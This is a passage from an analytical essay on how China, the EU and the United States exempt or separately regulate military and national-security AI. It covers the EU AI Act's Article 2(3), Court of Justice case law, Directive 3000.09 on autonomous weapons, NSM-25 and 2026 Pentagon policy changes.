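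One view is that ethics should rest on each state's sovereignty instead of universal standards. The phrase about "national or regional" norms looks like a diplomatic version of this idea. Another view is that the Communist Party should lead human control of military AI. "Human control" then concerns whose authority the human represents as well as whether a human is involved, which differs from what many Western readers would assume. An AI system that kept an officer in charge but weakened the Party's command over that officer would presumably not qualify as being under human control in this sense.

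The remaining principle is the strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security. If that is right, China left terms such as "human control" undefined on purpose. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, instead trace China's ambivalence about autonomous weapons to competing practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy, which pull the country's position in different directions. Diplomats, arms developers and technology officials could together produce a vague policy that nobody planned. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a government can find it convenient to leave a disagreement among its own institutions unresolved.

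Studies of published writing are also limited evidence of the army's views on AI ethics. Metcalf (2022) found only a handful of PLA sources that express those views with some authority. Metcalf adds that the army's idea of military ethics is fundamentally political, because the Party controls the army directly. Loyalty to the Party counts as an ethical matter, so a Chinese text on "military ethics" may have little to do with protecting civilians.

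### A people-centred approach

More recent official statements use a new slogan, a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". It appears in the views on military AI that China sent the UN in April 2025, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025). Under this approach, humans should always bear final responsibility, weapon systems must be under human control, and military AI should respect human dignity and human rights. The 2021 paper did not mention human rights, although the civilian norms did.

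Other parts of the 2025 document are less demanding. It does not repeat the call to ensure that humans can suspend weapons at any time. It asks countries to refine their ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions", which is close to the earlier formula. It also proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, which is a practical idea but would need much more detail before an army could apply it. China offers further exchanges on what a people-centred approach means, so its meaning is presumably still open to negotiation.

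MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesperson, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, also argued that humans should lead in military applications of AI and warned against leaving life-and-death judgments to algorithms. He was responding to reports of the US military's alleged unrestricted use of AI. His statement is clearer than anything in the 2021 norms, and it comes from the defence side of the government. But he was criticising another country's military, and a spokesperson's remark does not bind the PLA.

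## The European Union: an exclusion in binding law

The EU's AI Act leaves military rules to 27 governments, each with its own armed forces and intelligence services, whereas China's legislature left them to a single commission. The Act exempts the military from duties that regulators could otherwise enforce with fines, while Russia's code exempts it only from recommendations. The EU began with ethics guidelines that had no military exemption.

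### Autonomous weapons in the 2019 guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an expert group on AI with members from universities, companies and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which were voluntary and meant for anyone who develops or uses AI, including government agencies.

The group's draft of December 2018 listed four uses of AI that raised "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that hides the fact that it is AI, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The members apparently could not agree on how far these concerns went, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Working Group Publishes Draft Guidance on AI Ethics*. The final version kept the passage on weapons. It warned of an arms race and of military settings where humans give up almost all control, and it supported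 a September 2018 European Parliament resolution. In that resolution, which Article 36's *The European Defence Fund* (2024) quotes, Parliament asked for an international ban on weapons that can carry out strikes "without meaningful human control".

The guidelines gave armies little practical help because they did not explain how to apply their seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, to an attack. The AI Act later addressed some of the concerns the guidelines had listed. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it has no rule on autonomous weapons, which were also on the list.

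### Article 2(3), part by part

The AI Act's military exemption is in Article 2(3), which has three subparagraphs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording.

**Member states' powers.** The first subparagraph limits the Act to fields that EU law governs and leaves the member states their "competences" in national security. Competences are legal powers to act, so this subparagraph protects what governments may decide and does not exempt any particular kind of software. If a state makes its own rules on how its intelligence service tests AI, a regulator cannot use the Act to override them, even if the state has given the work to a private firm. The subparagraph does not mention the armed forces. It also does not define where the scope of Union law ends, which is for the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

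The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it directly to the organisation that will use it, or building it for one's own use. The exemption can cover both a targeting program that a company sells to an army and a program that an intelligence service writes for itself. Because it applies "with or without modification", it also covers ordinary commercial software that an army buys and uses unchanged for these purposes.

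Statewatch's *Automating Authority* points out that even a police force is exempt when it uses an AI system for national security, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not the type of organisation. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes a group of journalists who fear that the police could cite national security to freely use AI to watch climate protests. It adds that this may be more complicated in practice, and the case law discussed below supports that caution.

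The Act does not define any of the three purposes, which leaves some cases unclear. For example, it treats recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. An army that uses such software to sort job applications could argue that it is exempt because choosing soldiers is a military purpose. An unsuccessful applicant for a canteen job could reply that the army was acting like any other employer. The wording does not settle the matter, and "where and in so far" only means that the answer may differ from one use of the software to another.

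The exemption applies to the whole regulation, including its bans. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain aims, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They normally need authorisation in advance, though in urgent cases they may start without it if they request it within 24 hours. If they used the same cameras exclusively for national security, none of these limits would apply.

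The Act also covers providers and users outside the EU if their system's output is used inside it. Without an exception, an American company that analysed satellite images on its own servers and sent the Polish army a list of suspected missile launchers might have to comply. The last subparagraph therefore exempts systems that nobody has supplied in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This probably overlaps with the exemption for systems "used" for those purposes, but it removes a doubt that could have worried foreign suppliers.

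The paragraph does not specify whose defence or national security counts. As worded, a European firm that ran surveillance software solely for a foreign intelligence service could claim the exemption. This fits badly with the official reasons for the exemption, which concern the responsibilities of the EU's own member states.

Military developers can also rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a system reaches the market or enters service. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but an army testing a weapon on a firing range could still use the military exemption.

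### The reasons in Recital 24

Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles of an EU law. *Recital 24* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives different reasons for exempting defence and national security, although both start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

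For military and defence uses, the recital also cites the special character of the member states' defence policies and the EU's common defence policy. These policies are subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, the recital does not mention international law and refers instead to the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that apply to it.

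This difference affects the people these systems are used on. For military AI, the drafters pointed to law that states share, including the Geneva Conventions, but for an intelligence service's AI they pointed to each country's own rules.

Some countries have quite good national rules. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, describe the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act of 2017, which requires the country's intelligence service to take care that its data are accurate and complete and to use trustworthy models. They suggest that these requirements may be much the same as the AI Act's own on human oversight and accuracy, so applying both would add little. They then ask about states whose intelligence services have a questionable record. The recital does not resolve this concern, because Article 2(3) exempts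 a state whether or not it has national rules on AI.

The reasoning on defence has a weak point too. International humanitarian law is a sensible source of rules for a targeting program, but the recital also relies on it for "other AI systems" in military and defence activities. The Geneva Conventions have no rules on software that allocates spare parts or recommends officers for promotion.

Article 4(2) does not explain the exemption by itself either. It also requires the EU to respect the state's role in maintaining law and order, yet the AI Act regulates how police use AI. The treaty's chapter on foreign and security policy is a more serious obstacle to regulating military AI, since it rules out legislative acts in that field. But the EU does pass laws on the defence industry, such as its rules on how governments buy arms. It could perhaps have regulated the sale of military AI without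 telling armies how to fight, though the governments seem unlikely to have agreed to this.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Act the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 had a much shorter exemption. It covered AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. A recital limited the exemption to uses that fall exclusively under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Read literally, the exemption might not have covered a member state's purely national operations, which was surely not the intention.

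The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed this within months. Eighteen governments sent written comments, and at the end of November Slovenia, as chair, presented a partial compromise that exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". A Council progress report described this explicit exclusion of national security as the main change to the Act's scope, but cited Article 4(2) of the wrong treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The Slovenian text also introduced the argument that international law was the more appropriate framework for military AI, which passed into Recital 24 almost unchanged.

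France took over the chair and completed the first full compromise in June 2022. The Czech Republic then produced several more versions. By November the text excluded "national security, defence and military purposes", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The governments' ambassadors approved it unanimously, and ministers adopted it as the Council's position on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that a number of member states had wanted the exemptions.

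Civil society groups objected from the Slovenian text onwards. *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, by the digital rights network EDRi, treated the national security clause as part of a trend towards more loopholes for surveillance. The most detailed criticism is in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups endorsed.

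ECNL asked whether the military exemption would cover a company that developed a military system on its own initiative, before any government had ordered one. It also asked whether the exemption would cover soldiers who used facial and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission, and civilians who used the same system on the same mission. The final law answers only the question about companies, and not in the way ECNL wanted, because the exemption now applies regardless of the type of organisation.

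ECNL's main argument concerned national security. It reasoned that the Act would set basic requirements for products, such as accuracy, robustness and security, rather than regulate security policy, and that intelligence services need such products as much as anybody. A developer also cannot tell in advance whether a customer will use an investigation tool on a drug gang or a bomb plot. ECNL gave the example of Pegasus, spyware that its maker, NSO Group, nominally sold for national security. Police forces allegedly used it too, with human rights violations around the world. ECNL also warned that states could revive banned systems simply by dedicating them to national security.

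The warning about banned systems was legally correct, since the final exemption covers the bans. The product argument is persuasive for the Act's accuracy and security requirements, but less so for other parts, such as registration in an EU database and access for inspectors, which an intelligence service could reasonably want to avoid.

ECNL proposed a limited military exemption for operations "having military or defence implications" that fall exclusively under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed that any national security exemption be without prejudice to EU law. Its wording on military operations would have had the same problem with purely national operations as the Commission's recital.

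Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's short exemption and did not add national security to it. Parliament and the Council of the EU still had to reconcile their texts that autumn, when a Council note listed "Prohibitions, law enforcement and national security" as a topic for the fourth round of talks. They reached a deal in December after three days of negotiation.

The governments got most of what they wanted, including the exemption for national security and wording that applies it regardless of the type of organisation. Parliament may have helped restore the word "exclusively" to the final article after the Council's 2022 version of the exemption dropped it. Recital 24 still lacks the word, which creates problems for systems with both civilian and military uses.

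### The Court of Justice and national security

Governments and the Court of Justice had been arguing about national security long before the AI Act. The governments maintain, roughly, that EU law does not apply to national security because it is their sole responsibility, but the court has not accepted this.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), privacy groups and others challenged French and Belgian laws that required telephone and internet companies to keep data on their customers' communications. The governments replied that the laws were partly for national security. The court held that the mere fact that a state has acted to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Under the ruling, interception by an intelligence service using its own equipment can fall outside EU law, but an order to a telephone company to store or hand over its records is covered, because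 EU law already regulates how the company handles those records. On the same day, the court applied this reasoning in *Privacy International* to a British law under which the intelligence agencies collected communications data in bulk.

These judgments still let states protect themselves. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court allowed a government to order general retention of data when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. So when EU law applies, a government can often still take the measures it wants, but it has to justify them to an independent reviewer.

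A third case, *Commission v Poland* (April 2020), concerned three governments that had cited public order and internal security as grounds for refusing to take in asylum seekers under an EU scheme. The court held that states must interpret such exceptions strictly and must prove they need them.

Writing for Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou concludes that the AI Act's exemption arguably contradicts this case law, because the exemption covers private companies as well as state bodies. The court was interpreting the EU treaties, which rank above ordinary legislation such as the Act. Vogiatzoglou also sees the exemption as the governments' deliberate response to the case law. In 2021 they had tried to put nearly the same exemption into a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, which the Commission announced in 2025 it would withdraw.

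Constantino and van der Linden use the same judgment to make a more modest claim, that the treaty did not oblige the EU to exempt national security. This seems right, and it undermines the suggestion in the recital that the drafters were only respecting a limit on their powers. But the exemption could still be lawful. The court was dealing with states that wanted to escape an EU law that already applied to telephone companies. Here the EU's own legislature decided how far a new law should reach, and a legislature can normally regulate less than its powers allow. To strike down the exemption, the court would have to find that the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights required the EU to regulate these systems, which would be a bold step.

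The court would more likely keep the exemption and read it narrowly. It could apply its own definition of national security, which concerns threats capable of seriously destabilising a country, and ask a government to show that its use of AI fits. A police force that used AI to identify people at a peaceful climate protest would probably fail that test, while a service that used it to look for people planning a bombing would pass.

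The case law could also apply to part of an operation. Suppose an intelligence service orders a telephone company to hand over its customers' call records, and a contractor's program ranks the customers by how suspicious their calls look. If the program serves only national security, the AI Act exempts it, so nobody has to test it for bias or document how it works. But EU privacy law still governs the order to the telephone company, and a court could examine whether the service should have had the records. This would give the customers some protection, though not against a badly designed ranking.

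Until a case reaches the court, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exemption, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ considerably. Statewatch also expects the question to come before the court eventually. But somebody has to find out about a secret system before they can challenge it.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation left Article 2(3) unchanged. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) replaces the paragraphs of Article 2 on regulated products and on data protection, and adds one on overlaps with product safety law.

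The Omnibus indirectly affects the exemption. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a police force gains less by claiming that its software serves national security, because many of the duties it would escape do not yet apply. The bans already apply, so the first disputes over the exemption may well concern them.

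The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The exclusion in Article 2(3) applies to the whole Act, so an intelligence service that made such intimate images of a foreign official solely for national security would apparently not breach the second ban, though the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

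### What the EU does require of defence AI

Parliament has gone furthest in asking for rules on military AI. In December 2020 its Legal Affairs Committee adopted guidelines that would make autonomous weapons lawful only under human control and require that humans be able to correct or disable AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The full Parliament approved the report on 20 January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* called this an overwhelming majority, which overstates the margin. In the report, Parliament also asked for an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Like the 2018 resolution, the report does not bind the member states.

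The EU has more influence over the defence research it funds. The European Defence Fund, which has a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, supports joint research and development by European arms makers. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, points out that all 27 governments voted for the regulation that set up the fund. The regulation bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. It makes an exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

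The Fund also does not support any products that international law prohibits. All applicants must assess the ethics of their proposals, and the Commission then screens them and refers those that raise serious questions for a closer check. Unlike the AI Act, this process gives an outside body some control over the design of defence AI.

The exclusion is narrow, however. A company that designs a loitering munition can get money from the Fund if an operator has to approve each target. The project might also qualify if the weapon normally chose its own targets but had a mode that let an operator choose them, since the rule requires only the "possibility" of control. The regulation does not define "meaningful" control. Because the rule concerns strikes against humans, it does not cover a weapon that attacks only drones or unmanned vehicles. It also does not cover a program that suggests targets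 to an officer. The company could develop a version with no human control if a national government paid for it.

The European Defence Agency, through which the member states' defence ministries cooperate, covers a wider range of systems in its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The paper considers how armed forces can establish that an AI system is reliable, including through standards, testing and verification, and discusses legal and ethical questions and the people who work with the system. These subjects overlap with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A defence ministry could use the paper when writing a contract, for example to ask the supplier of a target-recognition program for evidence of how it performs in fog or against decoys. But the paper is advice, and the agency has no power to inspect a member state's armed forces or stop them from using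 a system that fails testing.

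## The United States: civilian rules that exclude defence, and separate defence rules

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its main rules on government AI are instructions from the president and the White House budget office to federal agencies. These instructions exclude defence and refer agencies to separate defence rules. The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, about nine months before the White House set principles for the AI that civilian agencies use. The department gives its own staff orders about AI, whereas the European Defence Agency can only advise armies.

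### How the civilian rules exclude defence

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which sets nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI. For example, the benefits of a system should significantly outweigh its risks, and the agency should tell Congress and the public about it where the law allows. Each agency had to publish a list of its uses of AI, apart from classified and sensitive ones, and correct or retire any system that did not comply with the order.

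The order published in the Federal Register (2020) excludes defence in two places. Section 8 leaves out the Department of Defense and any agency or part of an agency "with functions that lie wholly within the Intelligence Community" (the US intelligence services), so the order does not cover even software that assigns parking spaces at the Pentagon. Section 9 leaves out "AI used in defense or national security systems" by any agency, such as a program that helps the Department of Energy design nuclear warheads.

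Section 9 excludes AI used in national security systems "in whole or in part", which is nearly the reverse of the EU's approach. If an intelligence service and the tax office shared a program for matching names, the AI Act would apply to it, but the American order probably would not. An agency can also widen the exclusion, because it covers both systems that meet a statutory definition and systems "determined by the agency". The order still requires agencies to follow other guidelines for these systems, such as the Defense Department's.

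The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022, is closer to a general ethics code. It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect the American public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, according to the White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. This test would cover software that ranks Americans' telephone records, but hardly software that proposes targets abroad. But under a disclaimer, agencies may go on doing whatever the law already allows, and this expressly includes policing, intelligence work and the protection of national security. For defence and national security, it recommends "alternative, compatible safeguards" under existing policies. The disclaimer makes little legal difference because the blueprint is not binding.

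The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, can give agencies binding instructions. Its memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), excluded AI only "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System". The Defense Department was no longer exempt as an organisation, so the memorandum would normally have applied if the department used AI to shortlist applicants for a canteen job, a case that the EU's AI Act leaves unclear. The department had to publish only overall figures on its AI uses, not a list of them. The intelligence services did not have to follow the memorandum's minimum safeguards, though OMB encouraged them to.

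In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists describes the new memorandum as more flexible and driven more by the agencies. It keeps, word for word, the sentence that excludes national security systems. Both memoranda have a footnote explaining that other policies govern these systems, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

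### What counts as a national security system

The term "national security system" comes from a federal information security law, so Congress did not write the definition with AI in mind. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the current statute, the term covers certain information systems that an agency or its contractor uses or operates. A system qualifies if, for example, its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.

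A system also qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. This test excludes routine administrative and business software such as payroll and finance, an exception that also appears in *Definitions*, a section of the federal procurement rules. The U.S. Code (2011), in an earlier version of the statute, also counts systems protected at all times by special procedures for classified information.

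A program that ranks targets for an army headquarters is a national security system under several of these tests, and one that ranks telephone records for an intelligence service plainly involves intelligence activities. The Pentagon's payroll software is not a national security system. Software that allocates spare parts is harder to classify, because it is routine logistics in peacetime but could be critical to a military mission during a war.

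Under the test for classified systems, an agency could take that spare-parts software out of the civilian rules by moving it to a classified network, even if the software did the same work there. Still, an official can usually check a system against the definition's list of functions more easily than against the AI Act's "national security purposes", which the Act does not define.

### The five ethical principles

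The defence secretary adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current title of Directive 3000.09, defines them as follows:

- *Responsible*: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
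- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and how the department develops and operates it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: the department designs AI so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

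Several of these resemble the civilian principles of Executive Order 13960, which also ask for documentation, regular testing and a means of deactivating systems. The main difference is that civilian agencies should be open with Congress and the public, while the defence principles limit traceability to "relevant personnel". The defence principle on bias also covers only unintended bias, presumably because a targeting program has to treat some groups, such as enemy soldiers, differently on purpose.

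Nobody outside the department can enforce the principles. They have no waiver procedure and little need for one, since an officer can meet a standard of "appropriate" care in many ways. The public can read them but usually can't find out how the department applied them to a particular system. In 2023, three years after the principles came out, the directive still instructed officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice. Without such requirements, contractors and inspectors could not easily show whether a system met the principles.

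### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 version covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. A stand-alone program that recommends targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, even though its recommendations may lead directly to an air strike.

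A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target. If the operator instead chooses a particular formation of tanks and the drone homes in on those, it is semi-autonomous, and the directive does not require senior officials to approve it.

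The design of both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so a person need not approve each target.

The directive attaches more specific requirements to the phrase. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and turn the weapon's functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and limits.

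These rules would require the drone that looks for tanks to have a limited search area and a way to end the attack if it left that area. They would probably not require a video link for someone to confirm that each vehicle was a tank.

The directive's glossary defines terms such as "fielding" and "target selection" but not "appropriate levels". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises both the 2012 and the 2023 versions for this omission. The vagueness has a practical justification. A ship's defence against incoming missiles leaves far less time for a decision than a planned attack on a depot, so a single fixed standard would suit one of them badly. The drawback is that the department decides for itself what is appropriate in each case.

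### Who approves autonomous weapons, and who can waive the review

Most autonomous weapons need the unanimous approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making them available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

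Before development, these officials check the design, the plans for testing, and the risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown the weapon works as designed and that lawyers have completed a full review. A weapon must go through the process again if it changes substantially, for example by getting new algorithms or a new kind of target.

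The senior review process exempts some autonomous weapons, mainly defensive ones. A system supervised by an operator is exempt if it protects a base, a crewed vehicle or a deployed drone against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at objects, such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects are also exempt. None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

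The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials responsible for the review requests it. This power is significant because the directive itself sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it. But the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to test the weapon, allow human judgment and carry out a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so they would still apply.

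The public can read the whole directive but has learned very little about its use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or the department had granted waivers. An outsider couldn't tell which was true. Human Rights Watch (2023), which argues that building trust requires transparency, reports that an official told civil society groups at a January 2023 briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons.

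The department also enforces the directive itself. The working group that supports the reviewers consists only of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. Congress can question officials or pass a law, but the directive gives it no role in approving a weapon.

### National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, required a framework that would serve as a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10. The memorandum covered the intelligence services as well as the armed forces, and it applied to uses of AI that had nothing to do with weapons. The Trump administration has since rescinded it.

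The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) was meant to fit together with M-24-10, so that one or the other would govern all AI use by federal agencies. If an intelligence service used AI in an ordinary office system, however, the framework did not cover it, and the service was exempt from M-24-10's minimum safeguards. This gap probably mattered little in practice, because so many of the services' systems handle classified information and would count as national security systems.

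The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to remove human involvement from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, or to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. These bans applied to national security systems, which the EU's AI Act exempts from its own bans.

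Other prohibitions were weaker than they appear. Agencies could not track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" such as free speech, but an agency that also suspected a protester of planning violence could have tracked that person. The ban on unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their race or religion mostly repeated existing law. Despite a listed prohibition, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

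The framework allowed "high-impact" uses only with safeguards. These uses included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, job or right to enter the country. A program that ranked telephone records to find terrorists would very likely have counted. The list did not mention programs that recommend military targets, but they could still have met the general definition, which covered AI whose output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety. An army might have argued that the program's recommendation was only one of many things an officer considered. Autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09.

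Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in a realistic setting, train its operators and guard against overreliance on its results. A reviewer who had not helped develop the system was to evaluate it "to the extent practicable". The agency also had to give staff ways to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

Each agency's chief AI officer, after consulting civil liberties and privacy officials or others, could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that following the safeguard would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. This procedure was more demanding than the one in Directive 3000.09.

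Enforcement was again internal. Privacy and civil liberties officials oversaw the rules and reported to the head of their own agency at least once a year, with a public version where secrecy allowed. The memorandum and the framework both state that they create no rights enforceable in court. The civilian rules create none either, so excluding defence from them did not take away a right to sue. The exclusion did remove supervision by OMB, which is outside the agency using the AI. Under the framework, the reports went to the national security adviser, whose office also has an interest in the success of military and intelligence operations.

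### Impact assessments and notice

M-24-10 and the framework shared some safeguards almost word for word. Both required an agency to write down a system's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data quality. Both told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The civilian version also asked agencies to document which groups the system would affect most, and to pay special attention to underserved communities.

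If a civilian agency used AI to decide that a claim for disability benefits was fraudulent, M-24-10 required the agency to tell the claimant about the decision, explain how to contact it and provide information on any right to appeal. Where practicable, the agency also had to arrange for a person to reconsider the case. M-24-10 allowed exceptions, such as delaying notice during a criminal investigation.

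An intelligence service might use AI to classify the same person as a possible terrorist, causing the person to lose a job or be unable to board a plane. The framework required the service to assess the program's error rate and train its analysts, but it did not require anyone to tell the person. Its rules on notice and appeal protected only service members, federal employees and people with a federal job offer, for example when AI had contributed to the denial of a security clearance.

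Secrecy is a reasonable ground for part of this difference, since a warning could help a real terrorist escape. But M-24-10 already dealt with that problem in criminal cases by allowing later notice, for instance before a trial. The framework could have required notice once an investigation had ended, or given an independent reviewer access to the file, as courts sometimes do with secret evidence. Instead, it leaves complaints to officials inside each agency, and people can't complain about a classification they don't know about.

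Disclosure rules for waivers were also looser for defence and intelligence. Civilian agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, where the law allowed, so a reader could see, for example, that an agency had dropped a test for bias in a particular system. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to publish only the total number of waivers and how many were still active.

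## The United States in 2026: new defence rules and company limits

The executive branch had issued the American defence rules in force at the end of 2024, so a new administration could change them without approval from Congress. The Trump administration changed them in January and June 2026. Between those changes, the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on how the armed forces used its models, and the government declared the company a security risk.

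### The January strategy memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. The strategy uses the name "Department of War", which has been a secondary title of the Defense Department since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

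The Department of War (2026) puts speed first in its strategy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not quite do what its users intend. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

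Hegseth also wants new commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 principle of reliability, under which the department tests each AI capability within explicit, well-defined uses. A general-purpose language model has a huge number of possible uses, and a month is a short time to test even the dangerous ones.

The memorandum then redefines "responsible AI", the department's term for putting its ethical principles into practice. Models must not contain ideological "tuning" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers. They must also be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's contracts for AI services.

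Suppose a company's standard terms forbid customers from using its language model to choose people to attack. Under the new wording, that ban would not apply to the army, which could use the model this way whenever the law allowed it. International humanitarian law would still limit the attack.

The 2020 principles mostly concern how the department's own staff should behave, while the January passage sets conditions for the product and the company that sells it. The January passage does not cover testing, human judgment or when to switch a system off.

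Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of obstacles includes testing and certification. On its face, the board's power covers the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, since neither is a statute. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review, and this specific rule could arguably prevail over the board's general power. It is unclear from the memorandum which one applies.

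The under secretary for research and engineering is in charge of the board and is also one of the three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before development. Since August 2025, the under secretary has also supervised the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees responsible AI. One official is therefore responsible for removing obstacles and for many of the checks that others might consider obstacles.

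### Whether the 2020 principles survived

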